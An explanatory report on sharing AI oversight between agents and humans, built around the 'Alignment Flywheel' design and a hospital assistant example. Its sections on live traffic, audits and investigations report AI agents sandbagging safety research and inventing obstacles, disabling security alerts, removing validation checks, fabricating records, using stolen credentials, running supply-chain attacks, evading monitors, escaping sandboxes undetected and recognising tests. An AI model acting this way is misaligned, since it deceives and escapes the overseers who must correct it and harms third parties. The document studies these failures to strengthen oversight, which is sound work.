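# Dividing AI oversight between agents and people: automated discovery, grouping and patching under human norms, thresholds and release approvals

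## Why people cannot review everything, and what is delegated instead

People oversee an AI system by watching what it does, judging whether its behaviour is acceptable, and correcting it when it is not. If the system answers a few dozen questions a day, one person can do all of this by reading everything. But companies and public bodies now also run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by sending messages, calling software tools and changing records. These agents do far more than any staff can review. One response is to delegate part of the oversight to other AI agents, which search for failures, check them, group them and draft corrections. People still decide what counts as a failure, how much risk to accept and which corrections take effect.

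Suppose a system performs a million actions a day and a reviewer can read a hundred of them, spending a little under five minutes on each in an eight-hour day. The reviewer sees 0.01 per cent of the actions, and reading all of them would take 10,000 reviewers. Random sampling helps little if failures are rare. If one action in 10,000 does harm, 100 harmful actions occur each day. A reviewer who checks 100 random cases a day finds an average of 0.01 of them a day, or one every hundred days. In that time, about 10,000 harmful actions occur.

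Thorough testing before release reduces the need to watch a system afterwards but does not remove it. Developers build agents to work across many uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and testing behaviour over many steps costs much more than testing single answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes from this that people have to supervise agents while they run. But close supervision costs wages, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that it can also undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is its ability to operate autonomously. Sending the same reviewer more cases does not help either. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a person who has approved several hundred harmless requests is primed to keep approving, and a dangerous request late in the queue gets through.

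When people can review only a hundred cases, an agent that searches for likely failures can choose ones worth reviewing, instead of a random sample. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) accordingly treats oversight of a fleet of agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention. People can also cover more messages by making general decisions instead of ruling on one message at a time. A rule about medication advice, or a correction for a whole type of error, applies to every later message of that kind.

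Recent guidance on agents follows similar reasoning. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026, recommends that organisations define checkpoints requiring human approval and pair human oversight with real-time automated monitoring. Neither *Risks and Controls* nor Singapore's framework covers in much detail how agents and people would share the work of finding and repairing failures.

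### The Alignment Flywheel

*The Alignment Flywheel*, by Malomgré and Simoens of Ghent University (2026), gives the most detailed account of this division. In it, agents do the routine work of discovery (searching for failures), clustering (grouping similar ones) and patch preparation (drafting limited changes to correct them). People control norms, thresholds, escalation rules and release approvals. A norm is a stated rule about acceptable behaviour, with a severity attached. A threshold is the value of a risk or uncertainty signal at which the system blocks a case or sends it to a person. Escalation rules determine which cases go to a human reviewer, and a release approval is a person's authorisation to deploy a package of corrections.

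Under this wording, humans "can intervene" at these points, and whether they must depends on the risk of the deployment. The division also leaves out verification, the step that confirms suspected failures. Agents verify failures when a program can test the norm, for instance by searching for a prohibited phrase. When a norm requires judgement that nobody has formalised, the case goes to a human reviewer or an adjudication service.

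The running example is a hospital assistant that drafts messages to patients, summarises their charts and proposes next steps. This assistant is the *proposer*, the AI system under oversight. Before a draft goes out, a separate component, the *safety oracle*, scores it for safety and reports how uncertain the score is. Based on the score and its uncertainty, an *enforcement layer* allows the message, blocks it, requests a revision or escalates it.

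The oracle may come from an outside vendor, and no vendor can build in every hospital's approval rules or keep up with every change in regulation. Malomgré and Simoens therefore keep the norms outside the oracle, in a governance layer around it. Because of this separation, if the assistant starts to give unsupported advice about doses, the hospital changes the oracle and the governance data attached to it rather than the assistant. Malomgré and Simoens call this patch locality. Retraining and recertifying a proposer like the assistant is slow and expensive, while a patch to the oracle can be small enough for a person to review. However, the assistant continues to produce the same bad drafts, so the patient's protection depends on the oracle catching them.

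Five roles do the work of finding and repairing failures. An agent, a human expert or a mixed group can fill any of them.

| Role | Work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Red team | Searches for harmful cases that the oracle scores as safe | Candidate flaws |
| Blue team | Monitors the running system for drift, anomalies and gaps in checking, and steers the red team | Reports and audit priorities |
| Verification | Checks candidate flaws against the norms | Verified breaches |
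| Triage | Groups verified breaches into failure families and ranks them | Repair jobs |
| Refinement | Drafts patches, tests them and packages them | Governance batches |

A *candidate flaw* is a suspected failure that has not yet been verified, and a *verified breach* is one confirmed to violate a norm. A *failure family* is a group of breaches similar enough for the operator to fix together. In the hospital, one family might be unsupported medication advice, and another might be the assistant's failures to escalate urgent symptoms. A *governance batch* is one or more patches packaged with a version number, a signature and test evidence, so that the operator can release or withdraw them as a unit. The evidence includes *regression tests*, which check that a patch has not damaged previously acceptable behaviour.

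The roles communicate only through a shared, append-only record, which means they can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones. Every entry links to the entries that led to it. A batch links to the breaches that motivated it, and each breach links to the candidate flaw it came from. An auditor can follow these links back to find out why the system blocked a particular message. The record also lets an operator restart or replace an agent without losing the state of the work.

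The record supports two queues. The verification queue holds candidate flaws from the red team and live cases that the enforcement layer has flagged. The refinement queue holds failure families that await repair. Separating the queues keeps automated probes from overwhelming the people and agents who prepare corrections, because a probe must pass verification and grouping before it becomes a repair job. Suppose 1,000 verified breaches fall into 20 families. A reviewer with time for 100 cases can read five examples from each family, whereas going through the breaches one by one would cover only a tenth of them.

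In the Flywheel, an escalated case enters the verification queue, where an automated checker may handle it. "Escalate" therefore doesn't always mean sending a case to a human reviewer, as it ordinarily does. A hospital that wants a clinician to see every escalated case has to write that into its escalation rules.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The enforcement layer uses two measures of uncertainty. *Prediction uncertainty* comes from the oracle and measures how uncertain its score is for the current case. *Audit coverage uncertainty* comes from the governance layer and measures how little the oversight process has checked cases of that class.

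Suppose a patient writes that she has felt dizzy since starting a new medicine, and the assistant drafts a reassuring reply and proposes no clinical review. If the oracle's training data held few messages like this, its prediction uncertainty should be high, and the draft does not go out. Even if the oracle returns a safe score with high confidence, the draft does not go out if the hospital has verified hardly any replies about side effects under its current policy, because audit coverage uncertainty is then high. The oracle can be wrong even when its confidence is high, and its own uncertainty estimate is a poor way to detect this because the same component produces both the score and the estimate. The coverage measure adds information from outside the oracle about whether people have checked similar replies.

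The basic rule is short. Write *s* for the safety score, *u* for prediction uncertainty and *a* for audit coverage uncertainty, with thresholds *T* and *T′* for the two uncertainties:

- if *u* ≥ *T* or *a* ≥ *T′*, withhold the action and put the case in the verification queue;
- if both are below their thresholds and *s* is unsafe, block the action;
- if both are below their thresholds and *s* is safe, allow it.

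An action therefore has to pass three tests, and a good safety score cannot make up for a lack of checking. Operators can loosen the rule so that low-risk actions proceed under moderate uncertainty, and the system logs these actions for later review.

The protection the coverage measure gives depends on how the operator computes it. In the patient-portal demonstration by Malomgré and Simoens, a class of cases is a combination of case type, quality of evidence and urgency. Coverage uncertainty is 0.85 for a class until the governance layer marks it as audited, and 0.15 afterwards. The measure does not distinguish a class in which reviewers have examined one case from a class in which they have examined a thousand, so a hospital that relied on it would want a finer one.

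### Three modes of oversight

How much people do in this system varies with what Malomgré and Simoens call tunable oversight. They describe three modes.

At low risk, agents verify failures and prepare corrections automatically, and people look at anomalies or read periodic reports. At medium risk, agents group the failures and propose a governance batch, and a person reviews a summary and authorises the release. At high risk, people review individual high-impact cases, approve or modify the patches, and sign each batch before it goes live.

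The low-risk mode does not require a person to approve each release. A batch needs a valid signature before deployment, but the signature need not be a human one, and in the sample batch that Malomgré and Simoens print, the signature field reads "regression-verified". Their original proposal, *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), was stricter. It treated expert attention as scarce but still required a person to give final approval after automated attacks and regression tests. It also allowed a fully automated mode in which an agent applies fixes by itself, which is in tension with that requirement.

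Whoever classes a deployment as low-risk therefore decides whether anyone sees a correction before it takes effect. Malomgré and Simoens mention domain risk, regulatory demands and organisational policy as grounds for choosing a mode, but they offer no test for telling one level from the next. They also leave the burden of human review to further study, so the modes are still a design, with no measurements of how people perform in them.

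A more common vocabulary describes people by their position relative to a "loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The Flywheel's modes do not match these categories one to one. At medium risk, a hospital's safety officer is in the loop for batches but is not involved in most individual messages. Exception handling at low risk puts people on the loop, which works only if some signal separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. Periodic reports put people over the loop, a form of oversight that scales well but reveals harm to individuals late.

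### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

The idea of automating some parts of a task more than others is much older than AI agents. Early work on automation often used a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale has ten levels. At the first, a person does everything; at the fifth, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves; and at the tenth, it acts without regard to the person. A single number poorly describes a system that does one part of a job alone and leaves another entirely to its operator.

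*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A radar display, for example, can collect and sort aircraft positions automatically while a controller still chooses and gives every instruction. The paper proposes judging such choices first by their effect on human performance, then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision.

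The Flywheel's steps fit this model fairly well.

| Function | Step in the Flywheel | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Discovery | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Analysing it | Verification and grouping | Agents; people see anomalies and reports | Agents; people read summaries | Agents; people review high-impact cases |
| Choosing an action | Patch drafting | Agents | Agents propose | Agents propose; people approve or modify |
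| Carrying it out | Release | No human approval required | After a person authorises the batch | After a person signs each batch |

Agents do almost all of the discovery in all three modes, although people can plant an example for the red team to vary. As risk rises, human involvement grows mainly towards the bottom of the table. The fit is loosest at release, which combines two functions. Approving a batch is the last part of choosing an action, and the rollout that follows carries it out. On the ten-level scale, batch approval at medium risk corresponds to the fifth level. The low-risk mode is closer to the seventh, where the computer acts and then informs the person.

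The same functions occur in handling each live message, but with much more automation. For an ordinary reply, the oracle evaluates the draft, and the enforcement layer chooses an action and carries it out with nobody watching. People influence those million daily actions only through the norms and thresholds they set beforehand.

Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and this applies to the person who approves batches. A clinician who once read patients' messages now reads agents' summaries of failures that other agents found. The clinician can reject a poor patch but is badly placed to notice a failure that the search missed. AI developers, who increasingly use AI to oversee AI in their own safety evaluations, already face this difficulty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli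 and colleagues, 2026) warns that human operators may therefore struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself, and it lists methods for verifying that system among its research priorities.

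## How agents look for failures

People in the Flywheel are badly placed to notice failures that the search misses, so much depends on where the agents look. Candidate flaws come from the red team's deliberate search and from live traffic that the enforcement layer flags.

### One round of the search

Malomgré and Simoens describe the red team's work as a repeating loop of four steps.

1. The agent reads the norms and their severities, the version of the oracle now in use, and the record of earlier attempts that turned out to violate no norm.
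2. It looks for a severe norm that few past checks have covered. If a person has supplied an example of a failure, the agent starts from that instead.
3. It chooses a way of generating cases. For a language model this might be prompt mutation, which means rewording a message again and again. For a robot it might be small physical disturbances.
4. It generates a case and queries the oracle. If the oracle scores the case as safe, with uncertainty below the threshold, and the agent's own heuristic still suspects a violation, the agent files a candidate flaw.

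Suppose the hospital has a severe norm that urgent symptoms require escalation, and few past checks involve patients who describe such symptoms indirectly. The agent starts with a message about chest pain and writes variants. In one, the patient mentions "tightness on the stairs" in the last line of a question about a repeat prescription. The agent pairs this message with a friendly reply that answers only the prescription question, and the oracle scores the reply as safe. The agent's heuristic, a list of cardiac symptoms, matches "tightness", and the agent files the case. The entry includes the message, the reply, the score, both uncertainties with their thresholds, and the oracle's version, so a checker can reproduce the result later.

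The red team wrote the reply in this example, and the assistant may never write one like it. The search tests the oracle, so a successful probe means that the oracle would let a bad reply through. Live traffic is better for estimating how often the assistant writes such replies.

The fourth step also needs an independent check. If the heuristic misses the same harmful cases as the oracle, the agent won't report those cases even when it generates and examines them.

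In one demonstration by Malomgré and Simoens, the oracle scores positions in a three-dimensional space, and the program samples them on a grid of 8,000 points. The search is complete when the program has tested every point. Possible patient messages can't be laid out on a grid like this, so a red team can run out of ideas while many failures remain undiscovered. The blue team therefore tracks how many distinct verified breaches each search strategy produces per unit of time and replaces strategies that have stopped producing them.

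### Confident verdicts first

Candidate flaws wait in the verification queue, and one of the signals that determine their order is the margin between the uncertainty threshold *T* and the reported uncertainty *u*:

margin = max(0, *T* − *u*)

Malomgré and Simoens use the term "dangerous certainty" for how far the oracle's uncertainty falls below the threshold when it calls a case safe. With a threshold of 0.30, an uncertainty of 0.05 gives a margin of 0.25, an uncertainty of 0.28 gives 0.02, and anything above the threshold gives zero. The enforcement layer withholds uncertain cases, so a mistake there delays a reply, whereas a confident mistake goes straight to the patient.

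The margin doesn't measure harm, however. Ranking by margin alone would put a confident error about a clinic's opening hours above a slightly less confident error about an overdose, so the design also uses norm severity, novelty, urgency and audit coverage to set priorities. A large margin also doesn't make an error likely, because if the oracle's uncertainty estimates are any good, it is right most often when it is confident. Suppose 10,000 confident verdicts include 10 errors and 500 uncertain verdicts include 50. A checker reading in random order would read about 1,000 confident verdicts for each error, compared with about 10 uncertain ones. Ranking by margin is practical only because the red team's heuristic has already removed most of the cases that look harmless.

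A red team that starts with the classes that have poor audit coverage will test many cases that could not reach a patient today, because the basic rule already withholds replies in those classes. That work is useful before the hospital opens those classes to automatic replies. But the failures that reach patients now are in classes already marked as audited, which the red team would test last.

Harmless replies that the oracle wrongly blocks fall outside this search altogether, because the red team looks only for harmful cases with safe scores.

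### Candidates from live traffic

The enforcement layer opens an audit case when any of several signals appears during normal operation.

| Signal | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Prediction uncertainty at or above its threshold | A patient writes in a dialect that was rare in the oracle's training data |
| Audit coverage uncertainty at or above its threshold | Patients ask about a drug the hospital has just begun to prescribe |
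| A hint from the oracle that the case involves an unfamiliar kind of rule | A parent asks to see a teenager's records |
| Too many rounds of blocking and revision | The assistant rewrites a dosing reply five times and the oracle rejects every version |
| An anomaly in the monitoring statistics | The share of blocked replies doubles after an update to the assistant |
| A timeout | The oracle returns no score within its time limit |

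A timeout leaves the enforcement layer without a verdict. If the action is high-risk, the layer blocks it and opens a priority case. If the risk is lower, the operator may let the action proceed, provided the system logs and escalates it. The fifth signal comes from the blue team, which watches for drift, a gradual change in the cases or in the system's behaviour. The team compares block rates, timeout rates and the mix of decisions between versions.

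Most of these signals flag cases where the system had visible trouble. If the oracle confidently scores a harmful reply as safe, in a class the hospital has audited, none of them is triggered unless enough similar replies accumulate to shift the statistics. Deliberate search is supposed to catch such replies.

Live traffic produces failures that a red team would be unlikely to invent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent on the company's internal systems that disabled security alerts. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent applied the instruction to monitoring notifications as well. OpenAI also acknowledges that monitoring live traffic has weaknesses, since rare failures may take a long time to appear and safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next.

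Monitors also miss failures. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of a model that abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI's researchers noticed this themselves, but the company's misalignment monitors had not flagged it in most sessions. In a test the researchers built, the model completed about 10 per cent of the hidden grading items when the task was framed as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was framed as capabilities research. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) allows for missed cases by treating the counts from one of its own monitors as lower bounds. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much the monitor missed by running it on cheating attempts that people had identified.

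Detection can also come late. Agents under test at OpenAI broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July. UK AISI was quicker in a separate incident that month, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Its security monitoring detected a test machine connecting through Tor, an anonymising network, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Because the alert had shown the institute what to look for, it has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts.

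### Automated audits of language models

The best-known tool for deliberate search is Petri, which the AI developer Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a situation. An auditor agent then holds a multi-turn conversation with the model under test, playing the users and simulating the tools, and the software scores and summarises what the model did. Anthropic says each hypothesis takes the researcher minutes of hands-on work. The first run covered 14 models and found deception and unprompted whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

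Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the simulations more realistic. Development moved to a nonprofit evaluator with version 3.0 in May 2026. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that this version separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently.

Petri looks for bad behaviour by the proposer, while the Flywheel's red team looks for bad verdicts by the oracle. A hospital would want both. Auditing the assistant shows which harmful replies it tends to write, and those replies are useful for testing the oracle.

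Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI used Petri to test whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. Earlier incidents had involved such attacks. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, which asked the model only to complete a security exercise. Petri simulated every action, so nobody outside was at risk. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the model completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of runs. The behaviour became substantially less common when the instructions stated that anything unlisted was out of scope.

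That is a high yield, but UK AISI knew what it was looking for. The fall also means that the 29.2 per cent figure applies to only one set of instructions, and an auditor who had worded the task more strictly would have reported a much lower figure.

OpenAI gives its auditor agents more open-ended instructions and considerable computing power. The agents change the task or its environment, observe the model's response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI's staff validate findings that reveal gaps in the existing tests, then turn those findings into fixed tests for comparing later models. The company publishes these examples without the number of audits, the share of false alarms or the cost, so outsiders can't tell how often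 its auditors find a real failure.

### When a model suspects a test

An audit is informative only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it does. In 96 per cent of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This figure measures how often the model raised the possibility, which may not have changed how it acted.

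Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts link awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this level, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

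Auditors cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested without knowing whether it raises or lowers the failure rate. Suppose 2 per cent of transcripts contain a failure. If awareness suppressed every failure in the 43 per cent of transcripts it affected, and those transcripts would otherwise have contained failures as often as the rest, the true rate is 2 ÷ 0.57, or about 3.5 per cent. Most operators could tolerate an error of that size. But if a model recognises and avoids only the most serious traps, the affected transcripts are no longer comparable to the rest, and the audit could miss the model's worst behaviour entirely.

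Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how a grader will judge them, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking models even where the measured rates were wrong.

UK AISI met a related problem when it replayed its July incident in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Claude Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An auditor who discards every failure in which the model mentions a simulation would have discarded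 this one, even though the real incident looked much the same. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such cases as important evidence. Clean results are harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

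Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests measuring how well a model could evade an audit and giving clean results less weight the better it could do so. In UK AISI's December tests, which include measurements of this kind, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

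Alongside a UK AISI report of May 2026, Taylor, a researcher at the institute, gave the personal view that auditors could usually find hidden goals in the models of the time. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make oversight possible had weakened, some faster than the team had expected.

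For the hospital, this problem affects audits of the assistant more than probes of the oracle, because a red team that writes its own harmful replies doesn't need the assistant to misbehave. But if the oracle is a language model, it may also score a contrived case differently from a real one.

### An investigation too large to read

The Hugging Face incident tests how well agents search when people have no realistic alternative. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning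 and collaboration* (2026) says the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. The work used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript.

The agents made the investigation possible, but they also made mistakes that the researchers took some time to catch. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to highlight the most important findings, so the researchers had another large body of text to search.

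METR also found a more systematic fault. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent did not clearly say that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the action. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents lied but could not rule it out. A hospital that used one model as both assistant and red team would face the same risk.

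The choice of search terms also affected how many transcripts turned up. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for known signs of intrusion. A later search for any use of the agents' main message board returned 1,196. The first set was less than a quarter of the transcripts METR eventually reviewed.

### Estimating what the search has missed

To check how complete its transcripts were, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From the share it could trace, it concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because some transcripts had gaps, it estimated that it could see a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

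The same reasoning, which statisticians call capture-recapture, can estimate how many failure families a search has missed. Biologists use it to count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one red team finds 60 failure families and a second, working independently, finds 50, of which 30 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found 30 of the first team's 60, or half. If it finds half of all families, its 50 are half of the total, and the total is 100. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ families found and *m* in common:

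estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The hospital knows of 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 families, so about 20 remain unfound. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 8 families, and a rough 95 per cent range of 84 to 116 families in total. That range covers only chance variation. It assumes that the two searches are independent and equally likely to find any family, and red teams seldom meet either condition. The table shows how the estimate changes when they don't.

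| Situation | True total | Found by each search | In common | Known | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 100 | 60 and 50 | 30 | 80 | 100 |
| 50 further families that neither search can find | 150 | 60 and 50 | 30 | 80 | 100 |
| Half the families easy to find, half hard | 100 | 50 and 50 | 34 | 66 | 74 |
| Searches steered away from each other | 100 | 60 and 50 | 15 | 95 | 200 |

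In the second row, both teams write their test messages in English, and 50 families appear only in other languages. The hospital sees the same numbers as before, so it cannot tell from them that 70 families remain instead of 20. Two red teams that are built on the same language model or rely on the same heuristic could easily miss the same families in this way.

In the third row, both searches can find every family, but some families are harder to find. Each search finds an easy family with probability 0.8 and a hard one with probability 0.2. On average, each finds 40 easy families and 10 hard ones, and both find the same 32 easy families and 2 hard ones. Because this overlap is large, the hospital expects about 8 more families when 34 remain, nearly all of them hard to find.

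The Flywheel can produce the opposite error. Its agents read a shared record, which helps them avoid repeating old work, and the blue team steers them towards gaps. This is efficient, but it reduces the overlap and inflates the estimate, as in the last row. Comparing red team findings with live traffic has a similar effect, because the red team files cases with low uncertainty while much of the live intake has high uncertainty. An operator who wants a usable estimate has to duplicate some work by running a second search on a different model, with no access to the first search's results. The operator also needs a consistent rule for deciding when two families are the same, because *m* depends on it.

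Even when the operator makes the searches as different as possible, they will still tend to find the easy failures first, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. METR's check had a similar limit because it sampled messages from one board and so could not include agents that communicated only by other routes.

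## Confirming failures and grouping them into families

An overnight search can leave the hospital with thousands of candidate flaws. Many are not failures, and many of the rest are the same failure in different words. Malomgré and Simoens therefore put two steps between the search and the people who review repairs. The first checks each candidate against the norms and keeps only verified breaches. The second groups the breaches into failure families and passes each family on as one repair job, with a risk score and a few examples.

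The confirmation step can dismiss a real failure, and the grouping step can put one in a family of different failures, where nobody reads it.

### Checking a candidate against a norm

The checker first reduces a case to something a program can test, such as the text of the reply or the next step the assistant proposed. In the patient-portal demonstration, one norm prohibits certain phrases about changing medication when the evidence is weak. The red team submits a draft telling a patient that she could stop taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and switch to another drug. The checker finds the phrase "stop taking" and confirms the breach. A rule like this is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it matches only words, so it would flag the safe instruction "Do not stop taking warfarin before you speak to us" and miss "you can leave off the warfarin".

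Other norms call for a test that runs the action in a sandbox and inspects the result. Tests can be faulty too, especially when agents write them. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran agent-built tests to check that a correct solution passed and doing nothing failed. Over 1,451 rounds of test-building, 349 tests failed this check. A separate reviewing agent rejected another 638 that had passed it, most often because a shortcut earned full marks without the intended work.

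Neither a phrase list nor a test can check a norm such as "do not give false reassurance". The Flywheel would send such a case to human review or adjudication, but many operators would first try a *model judge*, a language model that reads the case and the norm and returns a verdict. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes this approach as common in safety evaluation.

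Because the red team consults past dismissals, wrongly dismissing one failure can steer later searches away from similar ones, whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

### How reliable model judges are

On some norms, a model judge agrees with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators labelled model responses for rule violations. The judge agreed with them 86.7 per cent of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.9 per cent. After correction for chance, the figures were 0.71 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

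Judges do worse when the evidence is spread over a long record. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with human majority votes on 200 cases from coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the human votes on concrete questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They struggled to tell whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through long log files.

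Judges also differ in whether they mostly raise false alarms or miss violations. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested a judge on replies from agents with a memory of past tasks. The judge wrongly flagged 112 safe replies but missed only 2 of 177 unsafe ones. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), human experts re-read 270 judged responses and found 26 missed violations, mostly subtle harms, and about 10 false alarms. The judge therefore missed about 13 per cent of the violations; the paper's miss rate of 9.6 per cent is a share of all the responses.

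Judges scoring the same cases can differ in which kind of error they make more often. Three of the four judges in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of human rights norms, missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. One of them, Fanar, missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm, but only about five when its instructions included examples. The fourth judge, ChatGPT, raised false alarms more often than it missed violations. A hospital therefore can't rely on a reliability figure for someone else's judge and has to measure its own judge on its own norms, then measure again after changing the instructions.

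False alarms are the safer error for the first filter, because a person may notice one among the examples in a repair job, but nobody sees a dismissed case. Too many false alarms still do harm. In the memory study, about four in ten flagged replies were safe, and a patch built on such cases would block replies that patients need. *UDHRBench* also reports a safety filter that disproportionately refused to judge the violating cases, so the hospital should send refused cases to a person instead of counting them as dismissals.

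Judges are weakest on failures that nobody has described to them. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which a coding agent looked up the answer to its task in the project's history. The judge labelled the action routine and identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the trick.

### Why a second judge helps less than expected

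Asking several judges and counting votes would solve much of this if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far they are. Their judges chose the better of two responses, which is a different task from checking a norm, so the exact figures may not carry over. With *n* judges and an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, the judges provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

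effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five freely downloadable models by giving each model two styles of prompt. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

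If two judges are each wrong on 8 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64 per cent of cases, and the second will catch 92 per cent of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on about 4.8 per cent of cases, and the second will catch only about 40 per cent of the first one's mistakes.

Choosing the second judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Among the leading models of 2026, however, Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same error correlation across companies as within one. A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models that return a verdict and a probability without writing text. Language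 models, even at high effort, repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such judge.

Mixing strong and weak judges adds information. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. Majority votes did not always improve, however. Three leading models alone did better than the mixture on a general benchmark, at 93.3 per cent against 91.5, but the mixture did better on a safety dataset, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0.

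No mixture of judges helps if the norm is incomplete. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that written requirements only approximate what people want, and that extra reviewing agents cannot remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. If the hospital's norms omit children's doses, ten judges can correctly agree that a dangerous reply about a child's dose violates none of them.

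### Auditing the dismissals

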